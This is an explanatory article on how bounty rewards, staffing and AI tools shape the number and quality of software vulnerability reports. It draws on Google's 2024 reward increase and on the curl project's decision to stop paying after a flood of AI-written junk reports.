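# Incentives in vulnerability research: how money and staff shape the number and quality of security findings

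## How a suspected flaw becomes a fix, and who pays for each step

Vulnerability research is the search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use to do harm, for instance to read private data or take over a machine. Large software companies, security firms and universities employ people to do this work. Others do it freelance or as a hobby, and AI models now do a growing share of it. Once a flaw is found, somebody has to check that it is real, judge how serious it is, repair it and get the repair to users. Often these are people who had no part in the search. How many vulnerabilities people find in a piece of software, and how many its developers fix, therefore depends heavily on who has money and staff for each step.

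Money and staff are unevenly spread. Commercial products depend on a great deal of open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and propose changes to. A project's maintainers decide what enters its code. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, volunteers maintain the vast majority of open-source software and were already struggling with security reports before AI-written ones began to arrive.

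### From search to CVE entry

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, splits the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. For example, suppose a program that fetches files from the web sets aside too little memory for one rare kind of reply, so a hostile server can make it overwrite other data in memory. The program might be Chrome, the browser that Google builds from the open-source Chromium code, or curl, a tool and code library from a small open-source project for transferring data over the internet.

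The finder may read the code by hand, run a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program malformed input until something breaks), or use an AI model in a harness, the software that gives the model code, tools, repeated attempts and automatic checks. The result is a candidate, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has yet checked. A careful finder checks it before telling anyone, usually by writing a proof of concept, a short demonstration that triggers the flaw. Some finders are less careful, and CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), guidance from the foundation behind the server software Kubernetes, lists demonstrations that do not compile and others that attack a copy of the project's code instead of the program itself. The finder does all this work at their own expense unless an employer is paying.

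Next, the finder reports the flaw privately to the developer. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder publishes only after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. A flaw that the software's developers don't know about, or that has no fix, is called a zero-day. Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* describes how a report to Google joins a queue that only the reporter and selected staff can see. Curl receives reports through HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports.

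The next step is triage, which means reproducing a report, judging whether it is a vulnerability and rating its severity. Google employees do this on a rota. According to Chromium's *Security Shepherd*, about 75 reports come in each week, and the person on shift aims to triage each one and assign it to a developer within two business days. They also look for duplicates and work out which released versions contain the flaw, and they can hand many crashes to an automated system that reproduces them. They don't have to work at night, at weekends or on holiday.

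Curl's founder, Stenberg (2025), explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the project had seven people to assess security reports in September 2025. They received three or four reports a week and usually answered within an hour. Assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven. Google received about twenty times as many reports, but its triagers assess them as part of their jobs, while a volunteer project has no payroll to cover the work.

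A candidate becomes a confirmed vulnerability when the software's maintainers, or a named outside reviewer, accept it as real. What counts is partly their decision. Under curl's policy, a flaw that only lets a hostile server crash the program will probably not count. Chromium likewise reclassifies most crashes of one common type as ordinary bugs. The invented flaw would probably count at both, since overwriting memory can lead to more than a crash. Still, two projects with equally sound code can publish different numbers of vulnerabilities because they define the word differently.

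Severity leaves even more room for judgement. Both projects use four levels, from low to critical. curl's team refuses to use CVSS, the industry's numerical scoring system, because it considers the system broken. It instead weighs how hard the flaw is to trigger, how common the necessary settings are and what harm could follow. Over about five years, the team rated only two of roughly eighty confirmed vulnerabilities above medium. Reporters tend to give higher ratings. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from two open-source foundations, warns that outsiders and AI tools inflate severity because they lack information about how people install and use the software.

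Whoever knows the code writes the fix. At Google, a developer on the relevant team writes it, along with a regression test that fails if the flaw returns. The security team then decides whether to copy the fix into versions users already have. Chromium's *Security issue guide for devs* asks developers to treat a security bug as an urgent interruption, but only within normal working hours. At curl, the maintainers who did the triage commonly write the patch too, with the reporter's help. For a high or critical flaw, they work in private and publish the corrected code no more than 48 hours before the release, so that attackers have little time to study it. Under the current policy, low and medium flaws go straight to the public issue tracker, where anyone can help.

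The release comes with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. One entry can cover several bugs. Google's security staff and the curl team each assign their own CVE numbers, and curl's maintainers also write an advisory that names the affected versions and the change that introduced the mistake. Until 15 April 2026, NIST, a US government agency, then tried to add details and its own severity score to every entry. NIST (2026) explained that it stopped because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and it could not keep up even in a record year when it completed nearly 42,000 entries. Many entries now have only the severity rating that was submitted with them, often by the software's own developer.

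Users still have to install the new version at their own expense. The finder may receive a reward from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. At Google, a panel of security staff sets the amount based on the severity of the vulnerability, the quality of the report and whether the finder proposed a fix. In 2025, an outside fund called the Internet Bug Bounty paid the rewards for vulnerabilities found in curl, but the project has since stopped offering rewards.

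### What each party gains

A bounty hunter works for the reward and for public credit in the advisory. Money may not be the main motive. *Economics of vulnerability disclosure* (Silfversten, Phillips and colleagues, 2018), a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, concluded that internal incentives primarily drive finders' behaviour, though external economic incentives also play a part. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, warns maintainers in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* that people also have incentives not to report, sometimes including cash.

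*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites press reports that the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. That price is for a reliable, exclusive means of attack, which may take several vulnerabilities to build. A report of one flaw in a file parser would sell for far less.

The vendor, CERT/CC's term for whoever makes or maintains the product, gets a chance to repair the flaw before an attacker uses it. A bounty also shifts risk to the hunters, because the vendor pays them only for successful searches. The vendor still has to read everything they send.

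A volunteer maintainer also gets safer software, but no revenue from it. Much of the benefit goes to companies that build on the project, and Pesoli and colleagues complain that these companies contribute unevenly to its upkeep. Economists call such effects on others externalities. Silfversten and colleagues list them among the features of the security market that shape behavior, along with "liability dumping", the practice of pushing responsibilities and costs onto others.

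A security start-up can advertise its product by finding a vulnerability in famous code, and customers can check the finding for themselves. Axios reported in early 2026 that Aisle, which sells an automated tool for managing vulnerabilities, had used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a very widely used cryptographic library. Aisle's co-founder used the occasion to say that no machine had been able to find such flaws at scale before.

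An AI company gains much the same thing on a larger scale. It can list its model's findings in a system card, the document it publishes on a model's abilities, tests and risks, and it can sell security tools on the strength of them. The same Axios article credited Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model with more than 500 zero-days in open-source libraries, and noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had launched code-security products within the previous month. Pesoli and colleagues point out what this does to the public record. Most published campaigns come from well-resourced organisations with strong reasons to report success, and the ones that failed or buried maintainers in false reports are much less likely to appear. (Two of the three authors have posts at Bynario, a security firm, so they have a commercial interest in the subject as well.)

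### The cost of a finding and the cost of a fix

Talk of what it costs an AI model to "find a bug" usually refers to the bill for running the model. Pesoli and colleagues object that this bill buys candidates, and that a candidate, a validated finding and an accepted fix are different goods. Their formula for the second of these is short:

cost per validated finding = (cost of generating candidates + cost of validating them) ÷ (number of candidates × share confirmed)

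Validation means reproducing each candidate and removing duplicates. Its cost is the number of candidates, times the hours each one takes, times the hourly cost of the person checking. The confirmation rate is the number of confirmed vulnerabilities divided by the number of reports or candidates reviewed. The cost per confirmed vulnerability is the cost of checking every candidate, including those rejected, divided by the number confirmed.

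Suppose a company uses an AI model to generate 1,000 suspected flaws for $2,000. An expert at $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each one, for a total of $50,000, and confirms 10% of them. The company has spent $52,000 on 100 findings, or $520 each. Even if the model had cost nothing to run, each finding would have cost $500. These checking figures match the low end of a rough estimate by Pesoli and colleagues, who allow half an hour to two hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour. At the high end, each finding would cost $5,020, including $20 for generation.

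An accepted fix costs more, because somebody has to write it, review it and ship it. The paper adds two terms to the numerator. One is for packaging the remedy: the patch, the tests and an explanation of why the change is safe. The other is for the recipient's time for prioritising, disclosure, review and release. If each takes four hours per confirmed vulnerability at the same $100 an hour, together they add $800 and bring the price of a fix to $1,320.

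| Change to the invented case | Cost per validated finding | Cost per accepted fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | $520 | $1,320 |
| Generation is free | $500 | $1,300 |
| Each check takes 15 minutes | $270 | $1,070 |
| 20% of candidates confirmed | $260 | $1,060 |

Faster checks and better candidates each roughly halve the cost of a finding. They reduce the cost of a fix much less, because every genuine vulnerability adds the same $800, however little it cost to find. A patch from the finder can reduce the recipient's share. Aniszczyk and colleagues say that even a patch the maintainers rewrite can save them hours, because it shows exactly where the problem is.

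Machines can also do some of the checking, which makes it much cheaper. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that looks for vulnerabilities in finished programs without access to the source code. The system spent $0.30 generating each candidate and $1.79 validating it by running the program. Validation still cost about six times as much as generation, but far less than the $50 in the invented case. The claim that checking must remain expensive therefore looks weak to the extent that a test run can settle the question. It is stronger where someone must judge whether the behaviour breaks a rule that only the project's own people know, or whether a patch will disrupt other software. A maintainer also still has to decide whether to accept a finding that the system has validated.

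The model is bookkeeping, as its authors say, and does not try to predict prices or supply. It also treats an hour of expert attention as something one can buy at a wage. At a volunteer project the hours come out of evenings and weekends, and when those run out, a larger budget for searching only lengthens the queue. In April 2026 CNCF described projects "completely blocked" at triage, and Kubernetes, which has more elaborate procedures than most, was beginning to jam at the next stage, developing and releasing fixes. For open source, Pesoli and colleagues would therefore measure accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. (They also propose a list of figures that anyone publishing such a campaign should disclose.)

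### The reporter's sum

The formula doesn't specify who validates a suspected flaw. A company that scans its own code pays for both the scanning and the validation. An outside finder can validate the flaw before reporting it or leave that work to the recipient. A finder who wants a reward gains from submitting whenever the chance of acceptance times the reward exceeds the cost of writing the report, a calculation that leaves out the hours the recipient will spend.

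In a hypothetical example, a bounty pays $500 and a candidate has a 1% chance of acceptance, so a report is worth $5 to its sender on average. If writing it takes four hours that the sender values at $25 each, the report costs $100, and the candidate would need a 20% chance of acceptance to break even. If an AI model writes the report for $1, the sender gains $4 on average, even though the candidate is no more likely to be accepted. At that cost, the sender would profit on average from submitting any candidate with a better than 1 in 500 chance.

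For every valid report, the recipient sees 100 such reports, which together cost their senders $100. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, has said that each might take "two to eight hours of unbudgeted, unallocated time". At that rate the recipient spends 200 to 800 hours for each valid report. At $100 an hour, that is $20,000 to $80,000 for a flaw that the programme values at $500.

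Robinson's figure is an estimate from experience, not a measurement. It appeared in Axios as a conditional remark ("If it takes a maintainer..."), and the guide Robinson co-wrote with Aniszczyk and others puts it at one to eight hours. CNCF says hours to days. The average over all reports could well be lower, since many can be rejected on sight; Stenberg wrote that the curl team quickly dismisses most of what it gets. But even at ten minutes each, 99 worthless reports would take more than sixteen hours. AI models have also made worthless reports harder to spot, because the reports are now fluent and very long. *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* relays complaints from several maintainers that the length alone takes up their time, whether or not the vulnerability is genuine.

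Report volumes have risen enough that handling them takes substantial time even at the lower end of the estimate. Node.js, an open-source system for running JavaScript programs on servers, normally receives six or seven vulnerability reports a month. It received more than 30 between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, up from three in the same weeks a year earlier, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress testing open source*. At two to eight hours each, 30 reports take 60 to 240 hours, or up to six 40-hour weeks.

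In slides for a talk, Stenberg gave money as one reason people send bad reports, but also wrote that many of them "think they actually have a case" and believe that AI can do the job. The chance of acceptance in the sum is the sender's own estimate. Somebody who has just used a chatbot to find what looks like a critical flaw may put that chance at 90%, and will submit for a small reward or none.

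Better candidates don't remove the problem either. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven AI models searched the core of Windows for bugs. A DeepSeek model had the lowest cost per discovery, finding 19 distinct bugs at $11 each. The paper estimates that these would earn $68,000 in bounties, more than 300 times what they cost to find. With a margin that large, people will search and report in quantity even when most of their reports are sound. Robinson has described such a change, from slop to a flood of relevant findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Genuine reports don't waste time on false alarms, but each one adds the cost of a fix, and several finders using the same tools often report the same flaw at once.

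Filippo Valsorda, a former head of security for the Go programming language, argues that duplication now lets recipients ban anyone who sends rubbish, because if the report did contain a real flaw, another AI-assisted reporter will soon send a better account of it. Somebody still has to read enough of the first report to see that it is rubbish. Pesoli and colleagues would rather charge those who have the money, and say that organisations that scan open-source code should pay for validation and a candidate patch before they report anything.

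Paid staff don't fully protect a bounty programme from invalid reports. On 1 October 2026, Google's bounty programme for open-source software stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities until at least the first quarter of 2027. ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026) reported that Google blamed a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

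## Google's bounty increase of 2024: what higher pay bought

Google runs separate bounty programmes for Chrome, Android, open-source software and other areas, each with its own rates. The Google and Alphabet Vulnerability Reward Program covers Google's websites and many of its apps. Its rates had barely changed since 2013, but in July 2024 Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. That reward is for a flaw that lets an outsider run their own code on Google's servers. Rewards for the lowest-priority products stayed roughly the same.

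*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses the increase as a natural experiment. Earlier researchers mostly had to compare programmes that differed in much more than pay. All six authors list a Google affiliation, three of them alongside a university. They worked from Google's private records, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

### How the comparison works

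Wang and colleagues counted the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported between January 2023 and December 2024 and that Google's reviewers accepted as real, counting duplicates once. Where rewards rose, they found 957 vulnerabilities from 487 researchers, including those from the Google Cloud programme, which split off in October 2024 and pays similar amounts. For comparison, they used 367 vulnerabilities from 199 researchers in two programmes whose listed rewards stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's services and the open-source programme, which Google has since paused. They left out findings from grants and special events, which Google often aims at its best researchers.

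The simplest test compares the average monthly number of findings before July 2024 with the average from July onwards. It can mislead if the number was already rising. A regression discontinuity test accounts for this by fitting one straight line to the months before the change and another to the months after, then measuring the gap between them at July 2024. If findings had been rising steadily, the gap would be close to zero. A regression kink test compares the slopes of the same two lines. This suits bug hunting better, because somebody who starts looking in July may find nothing until October. Neither test can separate the effect of the higher reward from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

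To measure how strongly people responded to the money, they calculated an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in vulnerabilities per month ÷ percentage change in average reward

An elasticity of 1 means that 10% more pay goes with 10% more vulnerabilities. The average reward here is what Google paid per vulnerability, which is far below the listed maximum.

### More findings, mostly in the most sensitive places

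After the increase, Google accepted 37% more vulnerabilities a month and paid nearly three times as much for each. The change was much larger for the products Google calls Tier 0, where a flaw could have global impact.

| | Per month, before | Per month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
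| Tier 0 only | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Comparison programmes | 14.9 | 16.5 | $1,783 | $3,142 | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

The Tier 0 row implies about six vulnerabilities in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after, so few that the estimate is very imprecise. Its size also depends on the formula, because a percentage change from a small starting figure can be very large. Economists often divide by the midpoint of the two values instead, which lowers the Tier 0 estimate from 7.24 to about 2.1 and raises the estimate for all vulnerabilities to about 0.33. With either formula, Tier 0 findings grew faster than the pay for them, while findings overall grew much more slowly than pay.

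Reports that the reviewers marked as exceptionally good also rose, from 1.5 to 5.7 a month. Wang and colleagues estimate the elasticity for these reports at 1.34, down from 2.16 in the 2025 version of the paper.

Higher pay barely changed the severity of the vulnerabilities people found. The elasticity for those rated high or critical was 0.24, about the same as for vulnerabilities in general, and their share did not rise by a statistically clear margin. The share rated low rose from about 2% to 5%. The evidence that higher pay improved quality is therefore about where people looked and how well they wrote up their findings. They seem to have moved away from Google's ordinary products, whose share of the findings fell by half.

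The tests for a sudden change support the same conclusion. In the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues estimated a jump of about two Tier 0 vulnerabilities a month, which chance would rarely produce. For all vulnerabilities they estimated a jump of 13 a month, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6, so they don't claim to have shown that higher pay raised the total.

Multiplying the counts by the average rewards puts Google's bill at about $53,000 a month before the increase and $202,000 after it. On the generous assumption that higher pay caused the whole rise in reports, the extra $148,000 or so bought 13 more vulnerabilities, at about $11,500 each. That is well above the average reward of $4,175 because Google also paid the higher rates for flaws that people would have reported anyway. The same calculation for Tier 0 alone gives about $17,600 for each additional vulnerability.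 That looks cheap for a flaw in Google's most sensitive products if the company's own staff would have missed it, a question Wang and colleagues leave open.

### Who found them

In this study, a veteran is anyone who had sent the programme a report before the increase, according to records going back to 2018. Veterans found fewer vulnerabilities in total after July 2024 than before, but the decline was not unusual, since some people leave or run out of ideas in any half-year. Newcomers more than made up for the decline, and they contributed a larger share of the total than newcomers had in the previous six months or in the second half of 2023.

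A small number of very productive researchers joined, but there was no great influx of new people. The vast majority of first-time reporters still never find a valid vulnerability. Veterans were a primary source of the rise in high-value findings, and the productive newcomers also contributed.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the programme draws on two kinds of people. Professionals depend on bounties for much of their income, and will work on harder targets or move to another company's programme if the pay justifies it. Incidental researchers find a flaw by chance while using a product, or hunt as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but more than that has little effect on them. Wang and colleagues infer this from patterns of output, and the inference is plausible. If it is right, Google probably drew some of its new professionals from other companies' programmes,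 so part of its gain came from work those companies lost.

### Other possible explanations

The main complication is Google Cloud. Cloud flaws made up roughly 40% of the programme's findings before October 2024, when Google moved them to a separate programme and publicised its rewards. Excluding them leaves 500 vulnerabilities from 266 researchers, and the total no longer rises, but Tier 0 and exceptionally good reports still do. Cloud publicity may not fully explain the difference, since in December 2024 Google also offered a large grant to a few of its top researchers, which took them away from ordinary bounty work. Still, the 37% figure deserves much less weight than the high-value result.

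The data also include only 18 monthly counts from before the increase and six from after it, so one busy autumn could look like a trend, and a delayed effect could go undetected.

The average reward is also an imperfect measure of price. It rose by 76% in the comparison programmes even though Google had not changed their price lists. The average evidently depends on which flaws people report and how reviewers judge them, so the elasticities reflect those factors as well as the change in rates. Google also redrew its categories in July 2024. The old price list had no Tier 0 column, and some of the increase could come from how reviewers classified flaws.

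Wang and colleagues know of no major price change at a competing company during the period, but Google itself made several changes. In April 2024 it announced that its programme for mobile apps would pay up to ten times as much in some categories. According to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, all its programmes gained a new way of paying researchers in June 2024, and Chrome's rewards changed substantially at the end of August. These changes could have drawn researchers towards Google in general or away from this programme in particular. Very few researchers moved between the programmes in the study, but the study didn't include Chrome.

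The study's largest omission is the cost of triage. Most reports to Google do not identify a vulnerability, and the study counts only what remains after reviewers have rejected those reports and merged duplicates. If higher rewards also attracted thousands of worthless reports, its figures would not include them. The $11,500 above is therefore a minimum, even if the rewards caused the whole increase.

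### The earlier estimate from HackerOne

An older study had suggested that paying more achieves little. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) analysed programmes on HackerOne, the reporting platform where Ng worked. It estimated that doubling rewards would bring the median programme only 10% to 20% more valid reports (an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2).

Comparing companies that pay more with those that pay less would not have settled whether higher pay brings in more reports. A company that gets too few reports may raise its rewards for that reason, which would make high pay look useless. Sridhar's Stanford thesis, *Hacking for Good*, describes a remedy called instrumental variables. This technique uses only the differences in pay that come from some outside cause, and its estimate is reliable only if that cause affects the number of reports through pay alone.

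The two studies' results are closer than they first appear. Google's elasticity for all vulnerabilities was 0.21, just above the HackerOne range. Tier 0 findings increased tenfold, but they had been so rare that this added only three a month, or about 8% of the programme's previous total. The increase would therefore be hard to see in a count of all valid reports that ignored their importance.

Higher pay can therefore change what the best researchers work on, even if it barely increases the number of reports. A company that raises every reward equally will mostly pay more for the kinds of reports it already gets. Google concentrated its increase on its most sensitive products. A smaller company might not get the same response, since few can offer $100,000 for a flaw or have professional researchers who already know their products well.

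### Rewards when AI makes reports cheap

Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024 because many bounty hunters started using AI tools the following year. Total findings kept growing through September 2025, but Tier 0 and exceptionally good reports tapered off towards the end, possibly because researchers had already found the easier vulnerabilities. Several other companies had also raised their rewards by then, so the decline is weak evidence that the effect of Google's increase wore off.

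Google's total bounty spending kept rising. heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* gives the total as $17.1 million to 747 researchers, up from $11.8 million to 660 the year before. The 2025 total included $1.6 million for 130 reports from researchers invited to a live hacking event for Cloud in June, an average of more than $12,000 per report, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

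*Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Google had already received more reports about Chrome that year than in all of 2025. Google was also finding far more flaws itself by using AI models to search the code. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. An outside report is worth little to Google if its own tools would soon have found the same flaw, so its security team changed the rewards to favour findings that add to its own.

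SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* describes the new terms that took effect that spring. Chrome's base reward for a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, fell to $500. Flaws that were easier to reach or exploit earned more, and a complete attack on Chrome could still earn $250,000. Researchers complained that some rewards were a tenth of what they had been. Google also asked for a short report with a working demonstration instead of a long explanation. The top Android reward rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack that takes lasting control of a Pixel phone's security chip without the user touching anything. Google said it was favouring flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding, and that it expected to pay out more in total in 2026.

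Two published rewards give an idea of the cut. Google (2026) lists $25,000 for a critical memory flaw in Chrome's graphics code that a researcher reported in March. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists $2,500 for another critical flaw of the same type, also in graphics code, reported in August. The two flaws may have differed in how easily an attacker could use them, so this comparison is only an illustration.

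In October Google raised the base reward from $500 to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for the most useful memory flaws and for certain escapes from the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, interpreted this as a partial retreat from the earlier cut. Google said its aim was to learn which flaws are the most severe and hardest to find, but good researchers may have lost interest at $500. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) adds that the new rates also cover reports sent after 30 April that were still waiting for a decision, so some researchers may have waited more than five months to learn what they had earned.

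Google has also reduced the time it spends checking reports. Its Chrome team estimated that triaging a report by hand takes between five minutes and half an hour or more, much less than the two to eight hours that Robinson suggested for open-source maintainers. Software now does much of that work, from discarding spam to assigning each bug to a developer. The team estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month, though it admits the saving is hard to measure. A demonstration that can be run automatically is more useful to a company with such a system than to a volunteer who has to set up the test by hand.

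According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the programme that Wang and colleagues studied receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long as before. Repeating their study today would miss most of that burden, because it would count each flaw once, however many people reported it. Google's latest change to the programme concerns disclosure rather than pay. Google will automatically publish reports submitted after 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, once it has fixed the flaw and at least 30 days have passed, so that other researchers and their AI agents can learn from them.

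### GitHub asks for proof

In *Raising the bar* (May 2026), GitHub, the Microsoft-owned company that hosts much of the world's open-source code, asked researchers for a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. A report that only describes what a flaw "could lead to" now counts as incomplete. Researchers may use AI tools if they check the results first. Findings without significant security impact earn branded merchandise instead of cash, and only if they lead to a fix.

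This changes the reporter's calculation from the previous section. An AI model can write up an imaginary flaw for a dollar, but it can't produce a working attack on a flaw that doesn't exist. Reporters can still fake demonstrations, and someone has to catch them. Honest finders also have more work to do, and one who finds a real flaw but can't exploit it may get nothing.

Two months later GitHub split its programme in two, and GitHub's *Next chapter* sets out the new rates for reports from 27 July 2026 onwards.

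| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers qualify for the higher rates with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. People without a sufficient record on HackerOne can send up to four reports while they establish one. If Google's experience is a guide, reserving the higher rates for people with proven findings is a sensible way to spend the money, since most of the response to higher pay came from a small group of skilled people. The four-report limit also restricts how many bad reports any one newcomer can send, though somebody with many accounts might get around it.

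When Google paused its open-source bug bounty programme, it directed researchers to another that pays for security improvements to its projects, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Other organisations have stopped paying for reports. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports that Intel suspended a bounty worth up to $100,000 per flaw. Experts suspect AI-written reports were the reason, but Intel hasn't confirmed it. The curl project, which has far less money, had already dropped its rewards.

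### Experienced researchers lose patience

Slow triage can discourage experienced researchers from reporting to bounty programmes. Shubham Shah, a well-known security researcher and co-founder of Assetnote, complained in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* that organisations now take far longer to review and act on legitimate reports. After a decade of contributing, he no longer expected to send original research to certain programmes because they "fail to understand the difference" between an established researcher and one with no credibility. The article suggested that some experienced researchers might turn to private research and invitation-only bounties.

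Shah's is a single complaint, and nobody seems to have measured how many researchers have left. Google paid more researchers in 2025 than in 2024, so there was no general exodus from its programmes that year. But the total number of reporters would be a poor warning, because it could keep growing while a programme lost the few researchers behind findings such as Google's Tier 0 ones. Google received about three of those a month after the 2024 increase.

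## curl: a small project that stopped paying for reports

Google could respond to the surge in reports by changing its rewards and automating much of its triage. The curl project could not easily do either, because an outside fund paid its rewards and seven maintainers assess every report themselves.

Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions, servers and other devices. No company owns the project, and it is not part of a larger organisation. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) explained that he has worked on curl full-time since 2019, typically for 50 hours a week, and that some of the maintainers can work on it full-time because companies buy support contracts. He would like many more of the companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts.

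### The bounty and the invented reports

The bounty began in April 2019 and ran on HackerOne (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). By September 2025 it had brought in almost 600 reports. It paid $500 for a low-severity vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of Stenberg's talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference. Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to identify a real vulnerability. Writing a report took a lot of work then, which discouraged people who had found nothing.

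AI models removed most of that work. In May 2025 somebody reported a new kind of attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, the latest version of the web's main protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. It looked credible, and Stenberg spent far too long on it before finding that the function it named did not exist in curl and that the sender had faked the debugger output.

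By early 2026, only one report in 20 or 30 was real. Stenberg suspected that people were submitting reports for the money. He called the top reward a "pipe dream" that led them to label every report critical, which was almost never plausible because the team rarely rates a flaw above medium.

The team tried less drastic remedies first. It added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four people admitted it, no one else did. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. In August, Stenberg complained on curl's mailing list (2025) of "a rather intense flood of rubbish" and suggested leaving HackerOne as early as September.

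The project stopped paying on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". It also stopped helping researchers claim rewards from anyone else for curl flaws.

### Leaving HackerOne and coming back

At the same time, the team moved its reporting to GitHub, and the number of reports fell. In about a month there, it received only eight reports and confirmed one. In his weekly letter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg wrote on 12 February 2026 that he could not yet tell whether the drop would last or was just a side effect of the move. Some AI-written junk had already arrived on GitHub.

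GitHub's system did not suit the project. Stenberg (2026) listed fifteen complaints about it in *curl security moves again*. GitHub sent the full text of each report by ordinary email, which risked leaking an unfixed flaw. The team could not publish rejected reports, although it wants every report to become public eventually, and it could not label AI-written reports to count them. It also could not discuss a report without the reporter seeing the discussion.

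The team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and new reports arrived immediately. In his letter of 27 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that the senders seemed to have been waiting for that inbox to reopen.

These reports were more accurate, however. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI-written junk began. A larger share of the rest described genuine bugs. Almost every reporter was using AI, so the tools that had produced the junk, or their successors, were now producing accurate reports. In May the average rose above one report a day. On one Thursday that month, a public holiday in Sweden, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as had arrived in two months two years earlier, according to the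 letter of 18 May 2026.

### Did removing the money work?

The project's own figures allow a rough comparison. Most are Stenberg's estimates or single-week counts, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Period | Rewards | Reports per week | Confirmed by curl's team | Invented reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | About 2 | About 1 in 6 | Few |
| 2025 to January 2026 | Yes | 3–4 in September | 1 in 20 to 30 by the end | Many |
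| February 2026, on GitHub | No | About 2 | 1 of 8 | Some |
| March to May 2026 | No | More than 7 by May | 15–16% in April | Very few |
| First week of August 2026 | No | 7 | 1 of 7 | No figure |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | No | 8 | None of 8 | No figure |

Invented reports have become rare. In mid-August 2026 the team banned one reporter whom an AI tool had badly misled, but Stenberg described the case as an exception in the letter of 14 August.

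The workload still grew. At the volume of September 2025, with one report in 25 confirmed, the team would reject three or four reports a week and have a vulnerability to fix about every seven weeks. At seven reports a week, with 15% confirmed, it rejects six and has a vulnerability to fix every week. Many of those six also describe bugs that need fixing. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg put the share of ordinary reports in 2026 that described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities at about 43%.

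Good reports also take longer to assess than bad ones, as Stenberg noted in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for an October talk. Once the team has confirmed a vulnerability, the fix is usually quick. The team has six or seven reports to assess for each vulnerability, so most of the effort probably goes into checking reports.

The curl team ended rewards and left HackerOne on the same day, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from ending the rewards. When the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, reports picked up again, so the quiet February was probably due more to leaving the platform than to ending the rewards. The junk reports did not return, which is the best evidence that the money had been attracting them.

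But the AI tools were improving during the same months. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other open-source projects were seeing more and better reports, people from 27 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, said yes. He called the poll unscientific, but those projects can hardly all have dropped a bounty that winter, so better tools probably explain the accurate reports. Junk reports can also increase without a bounty. At FOSDEM, an audience member told Stenberg that their project had never had one and had seen a 600% increase in such reports.

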